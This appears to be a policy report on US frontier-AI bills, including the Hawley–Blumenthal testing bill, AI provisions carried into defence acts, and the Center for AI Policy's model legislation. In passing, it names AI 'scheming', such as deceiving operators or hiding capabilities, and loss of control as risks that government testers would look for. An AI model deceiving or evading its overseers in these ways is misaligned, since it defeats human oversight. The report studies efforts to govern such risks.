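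The testers would estimate how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition includes loss of control, "scheming" (deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding capabilities), weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. Loss of control is loosely defined. It covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would include a chatbot that answers in French when asked for Spanish.

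The bill also sets no standard that a model must meet before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described fines for operating without "government clearance", but the bill bans release only if the developer doesn't cooperate, whatever the model's results. A company could submit a model, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. An Energy Secretary might try to read the duty to "participate" as a duty to wait for the results, although the bill doesn't say so.

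The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would cover standards, certification, licensing, monitoring of AI hardware and possibly a new agency. The department would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

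| | Framework, September 2023 | Bill, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations |
| Overseer | A new independent body | The Energy Department |
| Condition | A licence, which depends on the developer's safety programmes | Cooperation with testing |
| Incidents | Developers report them, and a public database lists them | No duty to report; the department tests for them |
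| Who learns the results | Consumers and researchers, through the database | The developer and Congress |

### Why testing replaced licensing

Neither senator explained the change when they announced the bill. Politics must account for part of it. Democrats held the Senate and the White House in 2023, but Republicans held both by September 2025, when FedScoop observed that President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's safety-centred approach. A new licensing agency had very little chance by then. But a wish to please the White House does not explain why the bill would ban releasing models without federal involvement, or why it raises the possibility of nationalising them.

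The framework also had a substantive problem, since a licensing body needs standards to apply. CSET, a Georgetown University centre for research on technology and security, responded that the government would first have to define safety, responsibility and harm. Two years later there was still no agreed test for a safe model. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress the data to write such rules, and licensing is among the subjects of the Secretary's plan, so the senators postponed licensing more than they abandoned it.

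The Senate roadmap had also put study before regulation, which led to delay. The bill would improve on the roadmap by requiring companies to open their models to the government during the study. Congress would still need to pass a second law before anyone could block a model's release.

### How much came from the safety researchers

Altman and Hawley both raised licences at the subcommittee before Bengio and Russell did, so the advocates were not the first to ask for them. The advocates have a better claim to credit for testing, which Malo Bourgon requested in December 2023 and Mark Beall in June 2025, both before the bill appeared.

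Sorting the bill's contents by their likelier origin gives a mixed picture:

| Part of the bill | Likelier source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal involvement before release | The senators | Hawley proposed licences seven weeks before Bengio and Russell testified |
| Testing for damage to jobs, competition and civil liberties | The senators | Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed technology companies on such harms for years |
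| Weaponisation and critical infrastructure | Both | Hawley's principles already treated AI as a matter of rivalry with China; advocates warned of AI-assisted weapons |
| A threshold in training compute | Both | Bengio proposed one in 2023, and President Biden's executive order that year used the same figure |
| Loss of control and scheming | Safety researchers | Neither subject is in Hawley's principles or the framework |
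| Superintelligence and existential threats | Safety researchers | The same |

The senators' older quarrel with technology companies therefore explains why there was a bill and why it had penalties. In Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), Hawley complained of a regime "where the corporations do whatever they want", a complaint he could as easily have made about social media. Safety research explains much of what the testers would look for. If no researcher had spoken to either senator, they would probably still have demanded information from AI companies before release, but with a focus on privacy, jobs and children.

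The July 2023 hearing may account for only a small part of the researchers' influence on the bill. The term "scheming" became common outside the field after testing groups published experiments on it in late 2024, so the bill's clause on scheming probably owes more to those experiments, and to whoever brought them to the senators' staff, than to anything Bengio or Russell said at the hearing. The choice of the Energy Department does not support the case that advocates influenced the bill, because the Future of Life Institute had suggested either Energy or Commerce.

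The case for the advocates' influence is unusually strong in one respect, because nobody with much power apart from the sponsors was pushing for this text. The White House opposed regulation, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that received the bill, wanted light-touch regulation.

The sponsors credited no outside group when they announced the bill. The announcement from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), was mostly about Big Tech, national security, civil liberties and workers. A memo the sponsors shared with reporters did mention loss of control, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Safety groups welcomed the bill without claiming to have written it. In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), one of its researchers was delighted that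 the senators took superintelligence seriously enough to mention nationalisation.

### Objections to the bill

The bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted. Congress often creates a programme in one law and pays for it in another, so funding could come later. But the department would have 90 days to set up a classified programme capable of testing the world's most advanced models, and without extra funds it would have to take the staff and computers from other work.

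The same review called the duty to hand over information a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into a real one. This is roughly what the sponsors intend. Their best reply is that Congress would have to vote for any further powers, and would have seven years of test results when deciding whether to continue.

Blumenthal promised that his bill would give the public the information it needed, but the text does not require anyone to publish anything. The Energy Department would send its findings to the developer and its recommendations to Congress. Representative Lori Trahan has said that her own bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open", instead of burying it in the national security apparatus. There are good reasons to classify a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, but they apply less well to a test of whether a model deceives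 its operators, where outside scientists would want to check the method.

That distinction also bears on the choice of agency. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide to Cantwell's committee staff similarly suggested that weapons tests might need national security expertise, while private testers might be better placed to judge deception and escapes. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and knows how to guard secrets, including a company's model weights. The Commerce Department already has a testing body, CAISI. Splitting the work may make the most sense, but neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor its rivals quite propose that.

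In 2023, opponents of licensing feared instead that a government board would decide which technologies could exist. Techdirt's *Two Of The Absolute Worst Senators On Tech Policy Team Up* argued that regulators are bad at weighing risks in a fast-moving field and would give up real benefits to prevent imaginary harms. A licence can also protect established companies, which have the lawyers and money to get one, and Altman's enthusiasm for licensing did not ease that suspicion. The 2023 framework was open to this criticism because it covered high-risk uses as well as giant models, so a small facial recognition firm might have needed a licence.

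The 2025 bill largely avoids the problem because few small firms can afford 10^26 operations. But anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system also counts as a developer, so a start-up that adapted a large downloadable model could face the same duties and minimum fine of $1 million a day as OpenAI.

Safety advocates thought parts of the bill were too weak. MIRI wanted companies to disclose models before training them and before using them internally, since a dangerous system could escape without ever being sold. It also wanted the plan for permanent oversight to cover international agreements. The bill goes slightly further on disclosure than MIRI acknowledged, because a company becomes a covered developer once it takes steps to begin a large training run, and the Secretary could then request information. But the company would not have to disclose anything unless asked, and the ban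 applies only to release outside the company.

### The push for a vote in September 2026

By the summer of 2026 the administration was controlling model releases without such a law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, describes how this happened. On 2 June an executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a wider release.

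This was the background to Hawley's remark that the administration was doing some of this "informally". He told Roll Call he was glad of it but wanted "a little more process around it" to ensure that testing continued. His bill would give testing a legal basis. Unlike the original FRONTIER Act, however, it has no clause limiting the government's other powers over models, so a president could keep approving releases in private.

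In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. Solender reported that they cited the recent attacks by AI agents and said, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The House was about to leave for six weeks, and the Senate would need 60 votes. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with a narrower bill of his own, told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible" (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

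The bill's committee assignment was also an obstacle. Hawley had said in 2023 that AI legislation would need to go through the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate sent this bill to Commerce, whose chair, Cruz, was negotiating another text with Amy Klobuchar. That draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On paper, the draft's power to block models went further than anything in Hawley's bill. By 29 September those talks had stalled too, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any markup would have to wait until after the election.

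At the hearing on rogue AI on 30 September, Blumenthal urged support for the testing bill, while his fellow sponsor Hawley promoted a new one that would make companies liable for reckless design. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) found that the other Republicans on the panel were mostly closer to the position of Trump, who had just hosted AI executives at the White House to sign safety commitments that he called "morally binding".

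Safety advocates were also asking for more by then. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups said the least they would accept was mandatory government standards, independent audits and respect for state laws. A year earlier, the group's president had praised the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as a serious attempt at guardrails. The bill set no binding standards, so it now fell short of the group's minimum.

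Adam Schiff has since proposed licensing without Hawley or Blumenthal. His MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which is close to what the two senators proposed in 2023. Cantwell's October framework would have NIST write the rules, and she may chair the Commerce Committee from January. S. 2938 will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. If its sponsors reintroduce it, Hawley will be in the minority, as he was when he and Blumenthal wrote the framework.

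## Failed frontier-risk provisions that reappeared in later laws and bills

The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill will lapse with the present Congress, but any member may put its text into another bill. Congress reuses text this way more often than the official record suggests. The political scientists Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson describe their research on the practice in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. Only about 300 of 10,000 bills become law in a typical Congress, but they found that over two decades about half of all successful bills passed as "hitchhikers", meaning that Congress enacted their complete text inside another bill. Counting hitchhikers roughly doubles the success rate, from about 3% to about 6%.

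*More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) found that twice as many members of Congress can claim at least one success when bills enacted inside other bills are counted. The sponsors of these bills are much more likely than sponsors of bills enacted on their own to sit in the minority party or hold no leadership post, so the extra successes go largely to members with little control over the agenda. The paper also found that more Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own.

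This is encouraging for safety advocates, who often work with sponsors who can't get a floor vote. But the 6% rate does not directly apply to frontier AI bills. It covers only complete bills that Congress enacted within the same two years, while most of the AI cases involve part of a bill, or a bill that returns after an election. Bills that pass inside other legislation also tend to attract less attention than major bills, so this route suits a low-profile technical measure better than one that large companies are fighting.

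### How to tell whether a provision is the same one

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, explain how a computer can find reused text. They split every version of the 11,081 bills from the 2009–10 Congress into sections, intending to compare each section with every other. That would have required 7.2 billion comparisons, so they first discarded pairs with little in common, leaving about 1.6 million pairs.

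For each remaining pair of sections, an algorithm that biologists use to align genes searched for ten consecutive words that appeared in both. It then extended the match in both directions, raising the score for each matching character and lowering it for each mismatch, until there were too many mismatches to continue. The method can therefore find a shared passage in two sections that otherwise differ. For example, a passage on break time for nursing mothers came from a 2009 Senate bill that never left committee, and it became law in the Affordable Care Act. The matching words covered only a little over half of each section.

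The researchers also had to filter out boilerplate, the standard clauses that appear in bills of every kind. Their examples include clauses that set up commissions, order reports or protect whistleblowers, which they considered peripheral to most proposals. In frontier AI policy, these clauses are often the whole proposal. A program that ignored them would miss the clearest case of reuse below, but including them would produce matches with many unrelated bills.

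The comparisons that follow therefore rest on reading and on the history of each bill, and they use four verdicts:

- *Copied*: long passages or detailed lists recur in the same order.
- *Adapted*: the sponsors or the bill's history link the later text to the earlier one, but its content has changed.
- *Similar*: the texts share an aim, but nothing shows that one came from the other.
- *Unrelated*: only the subject is the same.

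### Nuclear weapons and human control

In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill was meant to bar the use of federal money for a nuclear launch by an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control", according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. Five Republicans and 20 Democrats co-sponsored the House bill, which never became law.

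Congress returned to the subject in December 2024, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the section makes it US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, and that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons should still depend on "positive human actions". The section is similar to the 2023 bill but much weaker. The bill would have cut off money, while the section states a principle under a title that calls it a "sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion with no legal force.

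Encode, one of the groups that sponsored California's SB 53, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it helped develop key parts of the section on AI and nuclear weapons with staff of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. This claim is more specific than most because Encode names the committees that write the defence bill.

However, the principle already had powerful supporters. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop", and ExecutiveGov reported that the 2023 bill would have written this promise into law. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024, a month before the defence act became law, that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Encode may have improved the provision's wording and persuaded the committees to include it, but the group did not have to win support for the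 policy itself.

A ban closer to the 2023 bill returned in the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would essentially prohibit the military from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, and would also restrict autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A separate Senate bill, S. 4113, contains the same three restrictions, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. This overlap suggests that the draft is more closely related to S. 4113 than to the 2023 bill, which covered only nuclear launches. The draft's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is older than any of these bills and comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

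The ban could still disappear in negotiations. When *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two defence bills in mid-October, the House had passed its version but the Senate had only a committee text. In November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged Congress to pass the bill without extra restrictions that might hurt the AI chip industry.

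### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

The closest match is between a bill that Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025 and section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). Rounds had co-hosted the AI Insight Forums and helped write the 2024 roadmap, which asked committees to define AGI and estimate its likelihood and risks. His bill would have given much of that work to a group of senior defence officials (U.S. Senate, *S. 2604*, 2025).

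| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Start date | 1 April 2026 | The same |
| Co-chairs | Deputy Secretary of Defense and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The same |
| Definition of AGI | Systems that could match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None, though the text uses the term |
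| First duty | Analyse the path of AI models towards AGI | Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, and for reducing their risks |
| Limits on military use | "Ethical and policy guardrails" | Ethical, policy and technical guardrails to preserve human decision-making, and a study of people's ability to override AI |
| Money | Look at new ways to pay for AGI, such as loans and purchase commitments | Estimate the funding, staff and infrastructure that AI will need |
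| Meetings | No set frequency | At least every three months |
| Report and expiry | Report by 31 January 2027; ends 31 December 2027 | The same |

The committee's membership is also the same, and the technologies it must study appear in the same order, from "frontier and world models" through neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain) to new chip designs. Drafters working independently would not produce the same list, so the text was copied, with substantial edits.

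It is less clear which text came first. Rounds sits on the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's defence bill, and a member may introduce a separate bill to draw attention to language already intended for the larger one. If so, S. 2604 was an early public draft of a provision on its way into law rather than a failed bill.

Removing AGI from the committee's name and dropping the definition made the committee sound less speculative, and Lawfare noted that the law leaves the term undefined. But the edits also gave the committee a new first duty covering governance and risk, which the Rounds bill had hardly mentioned, and added language on human override. Safety advocates would welcome both additions, and so might a commander worried about losing authority over a battle, a problem the law calls for the Pentagon to study.

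DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that House and Senate negotiators had released their compromise text on 7 December, 11 days before it became law. This left outsiders little time to influence the final wording, so advocates had to work with committee staff earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped another provision, section 1533, survive the negotiations. That section orders the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it buys and develops. Protecting a provision from deletion is a contribution that the final text doesn't show.

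### A basis in law for the government's testing centre

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute without an act of Congress, so a later secretary could rename or close it. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 to match the new administration's priorities. A statute establishing the center would make it harder to abolish.

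The Future of AI Innovation Act would have written the AI Safety Institute into law in 2024, when a version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote, according to MeriTalk. Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn introduced the bill again under the same title on 26 February 2026, and Young's office called it a reintroduction in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). Because the centre's name has changed and the bill now follows President Trump's AI Action Plan, this report classes the provision as adapted.

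The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would give the centre 17 functions. These include examining ways to prevent the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and keeping a list of high-priority occupations for training. None of the 17 mentions loss of control or models that deceive their operators. When assessing AI systems, the centre would have to rely on information that is public or that companies volunteer.

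In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill for a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and in June 2026 it unanimously approved a successor, his bill for a Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that members agreed on the centre but not on how much to spend. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, compared with the $10 million at most that the centre received for fiscal 2026. Obernolte proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million, calling the lower figure "insufficient", but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number. Either amount would be only a ceiling for later spending votes.

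Obernolte and Lori Trahan had also included the centre in their June discussion draft, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). That makes at least five texts in two and a half years that would give the office a legal basis. The proposal keeps returning partly because it requires so little of companies, and those that already work with the centre may even prefer it to a regulator.

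Safety advocates supported a public testing body from the start, and Malo Bourgon had wanted mandatory test results to go to it, but advocates were not the main source of the bill. According to Senator Todd Young's office, its sponsors based provisions on the reports of the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. An earlier Young–Cantwell bill created that panel and became law as part of the defence act of January 2021.

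### Four bills that would have bound developers

The other four proposals put duties on companies, and none of them has become law in any form.

In November 2023 John Thune and Amy Klobuchar proposed a bill requiring organisations that use AI in the most sensitive settings, such as critical infrastructure, to assess its risks and certify that they met federal standards. The two have since worked on a successor, which their aides told Roll Call builds on the earlier bill. That statement is enough to classify the bill as adapted, but its content seems to have changed considerably. The earlier bill relied largely on self-certification, while the 2026 draft would have let the government block unsafe models, according to press reports.

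*The Beyer–Eshoo bill.* In December 2023 Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, to set rules on what developers must disclose about their models, including training data and known limitations. The original FRONTIER Act bears only a general resemblance to it. That bill also required a public report with each new model, but it gave the job to the Commerce Department and focused on catastrophic risk. Beyer is contributing more directly to current legislation as a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act.

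*The Romney group's framework and bill.* In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for reducing extreme risks from AI, which left open whether the overseer should be an existing department or a new agency. That December, joined by Maggie Hassan, they introduced a bill that chose the Commerce Department and gave it an office to review frontier models. Two years later, the FRONTIER Act and its rivals also chose Commerce and covered the same weapons and cyber threats. This overlap is weak evidence that the later bills drew on the Romney group's work. Commerce was the easy choice because it already housed the testing centre, and policy writers had used this list of weapons for years.

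In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, proposed an AI whistleblower bill that would bar AI companies from punishing employees who report dangers or violations of the law. Obernolte and Lieu introduced a House version. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that Obernolte wrote with Trahan, also included job protection for people who report problems. That clause was probably adapted from the 2025 bill, since Obernolte worked on both. The July text did not include the clause.

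People worried about catastrophic risk had more influence on the whistleblower bill than on the other three. In June 2024, a group of current and former AI company employees, including William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Saunders repeated the warning to a Senate subcommittee that September. But Grassley has championed whistleblowers in every part of government for decades and needed little persuading. The employees probably gave him a reason to extend that work to the AI industry in 2025.

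### Borrowing between Congress and the states

The borrowing between state laws and federal bills seems to have run mainly from the states to Congress. The original FRONTIER Act took its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, which descends from SB 1047. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, two months before the Romney group published its framework, and it included whistleblower protections a year before Grassley's bill did. New York's RAISE Act, introduced in 2025, has more in common with the California bills than with any failed federal bill described here. Both states' threshold of 10^26 training operations does have a federal origin, but it came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023 rather than from a failed bill.

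### What survived, and whom it binds

| Earlier text | Later text | Verdict | Whom the later text governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money for nuclear launches without "meaningful human control" (April 2023) | Statement of policy on "positive human actions" (law, December 2024) | Similar | The government, as a principle |
| The same | Near-ban on AI nuclear launches (Senate defence bill, June 2026) | Similar | The Pentagon |
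| AGI steering committee (July 2025) | AI futures steering committee (law, December 2025) | Copied, then edited | The Pentagon |
| AI Safety Institute in statute (2024) | CAISI in statute (Senate and House bills, 2026) | Adapted | The Commerce Department |
| Risk assessment and self-certification (November 2023) | Thune–Klobuchar successor (2026 draft) | Adapted | AI companies |
| Disclosure rules for foundation models (December 2023) | Public reports in the FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Similar | Developers |
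| Commerce Department review of extreme risks (December 2024) | Regulator in the FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Similar | Developers |
| Protection for AI whistleblowers (May 2025) | Job protection in the Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Probably adapted | AI companies |

Two of the later texts are law, but neither binds developers. One states a principle, and the other requires officials to meet, study and report. Two of the four matches classed as copied or adapted would regulate companies, but Congress has enacted neither.

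The other AI sections of the 2026 defence act follow the same pattern. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes, alongside the steering committee, sections that direct the Secretary of Defense to set up a team for assessing models and a task force on isolated test environments. Lawfare mentions another that has the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage, which companies would not have to follow. The closest the act comes to a binding rule may be its security requirements for AI systems that the Pentagon buys, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) includes among the act's notable provisions. A developer could avoid those requirements by not selling to the Pentagon, though few would want to.

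Part of the explanation is that the Armed Services Committees, which oversee the Pentagon, write the defence bill. A clause that regulates private companies belongs to other committees, whose leaders can object to it. Provisions on what the Defense Department should study therefore get in far more easily than provisions on what companies such as OpenAI must do. The chip export bills, which do restrict companies, are now close to passing, but only after the chair of another committee agreed.

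### Why a match may prove little about influence

Two bills can resemble each other because both drew on the same source. The nuclear provisions drew on existing Pentagon policy, and the CAISI bills drew on an advisory committee's reports. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that an earlier bill inspired a later one, which might have looked much the same without it.

Bills can also resemble each other because the professional drafters in each chamber reuse wording that has worked before. A 90-day deadline, an unclassified report with a classified annex, or an order to act "in consultation with" another agency is therefore almost no evidence of where a policy came from. Long, unusual shared passages are better evidence, so the list of technologies in the steering committee provision is convincing, while the list of weapons in the Romney bill is not.

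Finally, the staff might have written the provision anyway. In all four of the stronger matches, at least one sponsor of the earlier text had a part in the later one or sat on the committee that wrote it. Rounds, Young and Cantwell, Thune and Klobuchar, and Obernolte each appear to have kept pursuing their own ideas. Advocates may still have suggested an idea at the beginning or kept a sponsor interested after a defeat. But the reused text is evidence of the sponsors' persistence, and crediting that persistence to anyone outside Congress would require further evidence.

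None of the failed frontier AI provisions has yet been taken over by a powerful legislator with no prior commitment to the subject, as happened with car safety in the 1960s. According to LegBranch, after Senate Commerce Committee chair Warren Magnuson had a difficult re-election in 1962, his staff encouraged him to take on new subjects, and together they searched for an issue to champion. A junior colleague, Abraham Ribicoff, had a vehicle safety bill that had failed. Magnuson put much of its language into a new bill, which became law in 1966.

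## The Center for AI Policy's model bill and the cost of advocacy

Magnuson's staff looked for a cause and found a failed bill they could reuse. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) instead began by writing a strict bill on frontier AI, which it explained to congressional offices in the hope that Congress would want it after a disaster. The group ran out of money in 2025. By then its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, had published its budget, its results and his complaints about donors, so it is possible to examine what this kind of influence costs.

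Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* (2023) they said they wanted the government to have a "stop button for AI". A federal authority would monitor hardware, license advanced systems and, in a clear emergency, shut down frontier development. Much of the original team soon left. Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, had joined to write legislation and ended up managing the staff and raising money as well. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that may lobby for particular laws and endorse candidates, but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts.

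### A bill with no sponsor

CAIP published its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 9 April 2024. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) invited congressional offices to use all or part of it. By then the group had held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill, but no member of Congress had agreed to sponsor the bill. Five weeks later, Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) attacked the Senate working group for producing no legislation.

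The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, went through the bill section by section. It would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into four levels of concern:

- *Low*: systems trained with fewer than 10^24 operations, which would face no restrictions.
- *Medium*: systems above that threshold. Developers would register their training plans, test the model every month, and stop training if it scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks.
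- *High*: systems at or near the frontier, or with a capability that could pose a major security risk. Developers would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment.
- *Extremely high*: a level for the agency to define within a year. It might have required mathematical proof that a system was safe.

Under the bill, randomly chosen panels of three officials would have decided each permit application within 60 days, partly on the applicant's reputation. Anyone who trained a model after the agency refused a permit could have gone to prison for 10 to 25 years. The president could have declared an AI emergency for up to a year, seized model weights and halted all frontier AI development.

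Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called this an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of technology, called it the most authoritarian technology bill of his career. Chilson also found the clause that is hardest to defend, which would have let the agency reissue a rule Congress had rejected after changing a single threshold by 20%. Mowshowitz liked the bill overall but wanted that clause removed, and he worried that the agency could refuse a permit to a company it disliked.

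Mowshowitz also showed the text to an acquaintance with political campaign experience, who thought it was professionally drafted but that creating a new agency was a serious mistake, because an existing one could start work sooner. Most later sponsors have made the same judgement and given the job to the Commerce or Energy Department.

A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a rewritten bill. Green-Lowe described it as friendlier to Republicans, with more work for private auditors and less for officials.

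| | CAIP bill, April 2024 | CAIP bill, April 2025 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | A new agency | A small new office | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^24 training operations | Developers of general-purpose systems who spend at least $1 billion on training | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for the richest |
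| Before release | Four kinds of permit | An independent audit, then a deployment permit | No permit; licensed private verifiers assess the largest developers |
| Emergencies | The president may act for up to a year | Set procedures, with compensation for innocent parties | The Commerce Secretary may issue orders of 45 or 90 days |

The detailed 2025 version of CAIP's model bill has much the same outline as the FRONTIER Act, which came 15 months later. But the Act lacks the permit, the most distinctive part of CAIP's bill, and the Act's sponsors had closer models for their verifiers and audits in Fathom's work and in state laws. Nothing in the Act's public history links it to CAIP.

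### What CAIP counted as results

In May 2025 Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 appearances in mainstream media. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. They tried to meet with most of the staff responsible for AI policy for half an hour each quarter. Green-Lowe was startled by how many had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe.

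The budget for ten people was about $1.6 million a year, or $160,000 each. CAIP averaged about six full-time staff over nearly two years, so at that rate it would have spent roughly $1.8 million, or about $4,500 per meeting if meetings had been its only product. The true figure is probably lower because the first staff were volunteers.

CAIP's clearest results were three cases in which a congressional office accepted its edits to a draft bill. One kind of edit strengthened the powers of a safety office. By the same arithmetic, each accepted edit cost about $600,000, and none of the bills became law. Green-Lowe would not name the offices, saying this would breach Washington norms. That may well be true, but without the names outsiders cannot check his best evidence.

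CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only group listed as endorsing a bill that would have funded standards for screening buyers of synthetic DNA, which terrorists might use to make a weapon. A lone endorser has a better claim to have made a difference than one of many signatories of an open letter. Green-Lowe at first described this bill as requiring laboratories to check their customers' identities, but he corrected his post after a reader pointed out that the bill only called for standards.

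In 2025 several offices invited the group to propose AI safety measures for the annual spending and defence bills, and it submitted fifteen. It closed before Congress finished that year's defence act.

### Researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe drew on CAIP's troubles to argue that people worried about AI were funding far too much policy research and far too little lobbying. *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) summarises this argument in seven posts.

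His main evidence was a headcount. Using job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn, he counted 202.5 full-time researchers on American AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to one. He left out technical researchers, professors and his own staff. If every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a professional, the ratio would still be almost three to one. He kept the list of names private because some organisations avoid publicity, but offered to show it to people with specific questions.

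Green-Lowe argued from this ratio that researchers are support workers, whose value depends on how many people's work they can improve. He compared them to surveyors, since one surveyor is a great help to a thousand builders but nearly useless to two. He also suggested that the value of the whole effort is roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy.

That formula alone does not justify his preference for more advocates than researchers. If quality and power each rose in proportion to staff, an even split would be best. Moving about 73 of the 258 people from research to advocacy would raise the product by nearly half, but moving any more would reduce that gain. His preference also depends on his claims that the field has largely finished the basic research and that its ideas will remain useful.

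The formula also assumes that the ideas are good. If a proposed law would do harm, more advocacy makes things worse, which worries many donors. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) quotes Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who in 2023 "tentatively" favoured some policies, having seen no consensus two years earlier. Green-Lowe replied that there was no longer any excuse for being tentative. He argued that developers should have to consult someone else, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model, and could not see how that would be worse than the present arrangement. This argument is persuasive for a light requirement but much less so for the 2024 bill, with its four permits and long prison terms.

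The scheming clause in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill complicates both sides' arguments, since it probably required the published experiments as well as someone to bring them to the senators' staff.

### Why donors stopped paying

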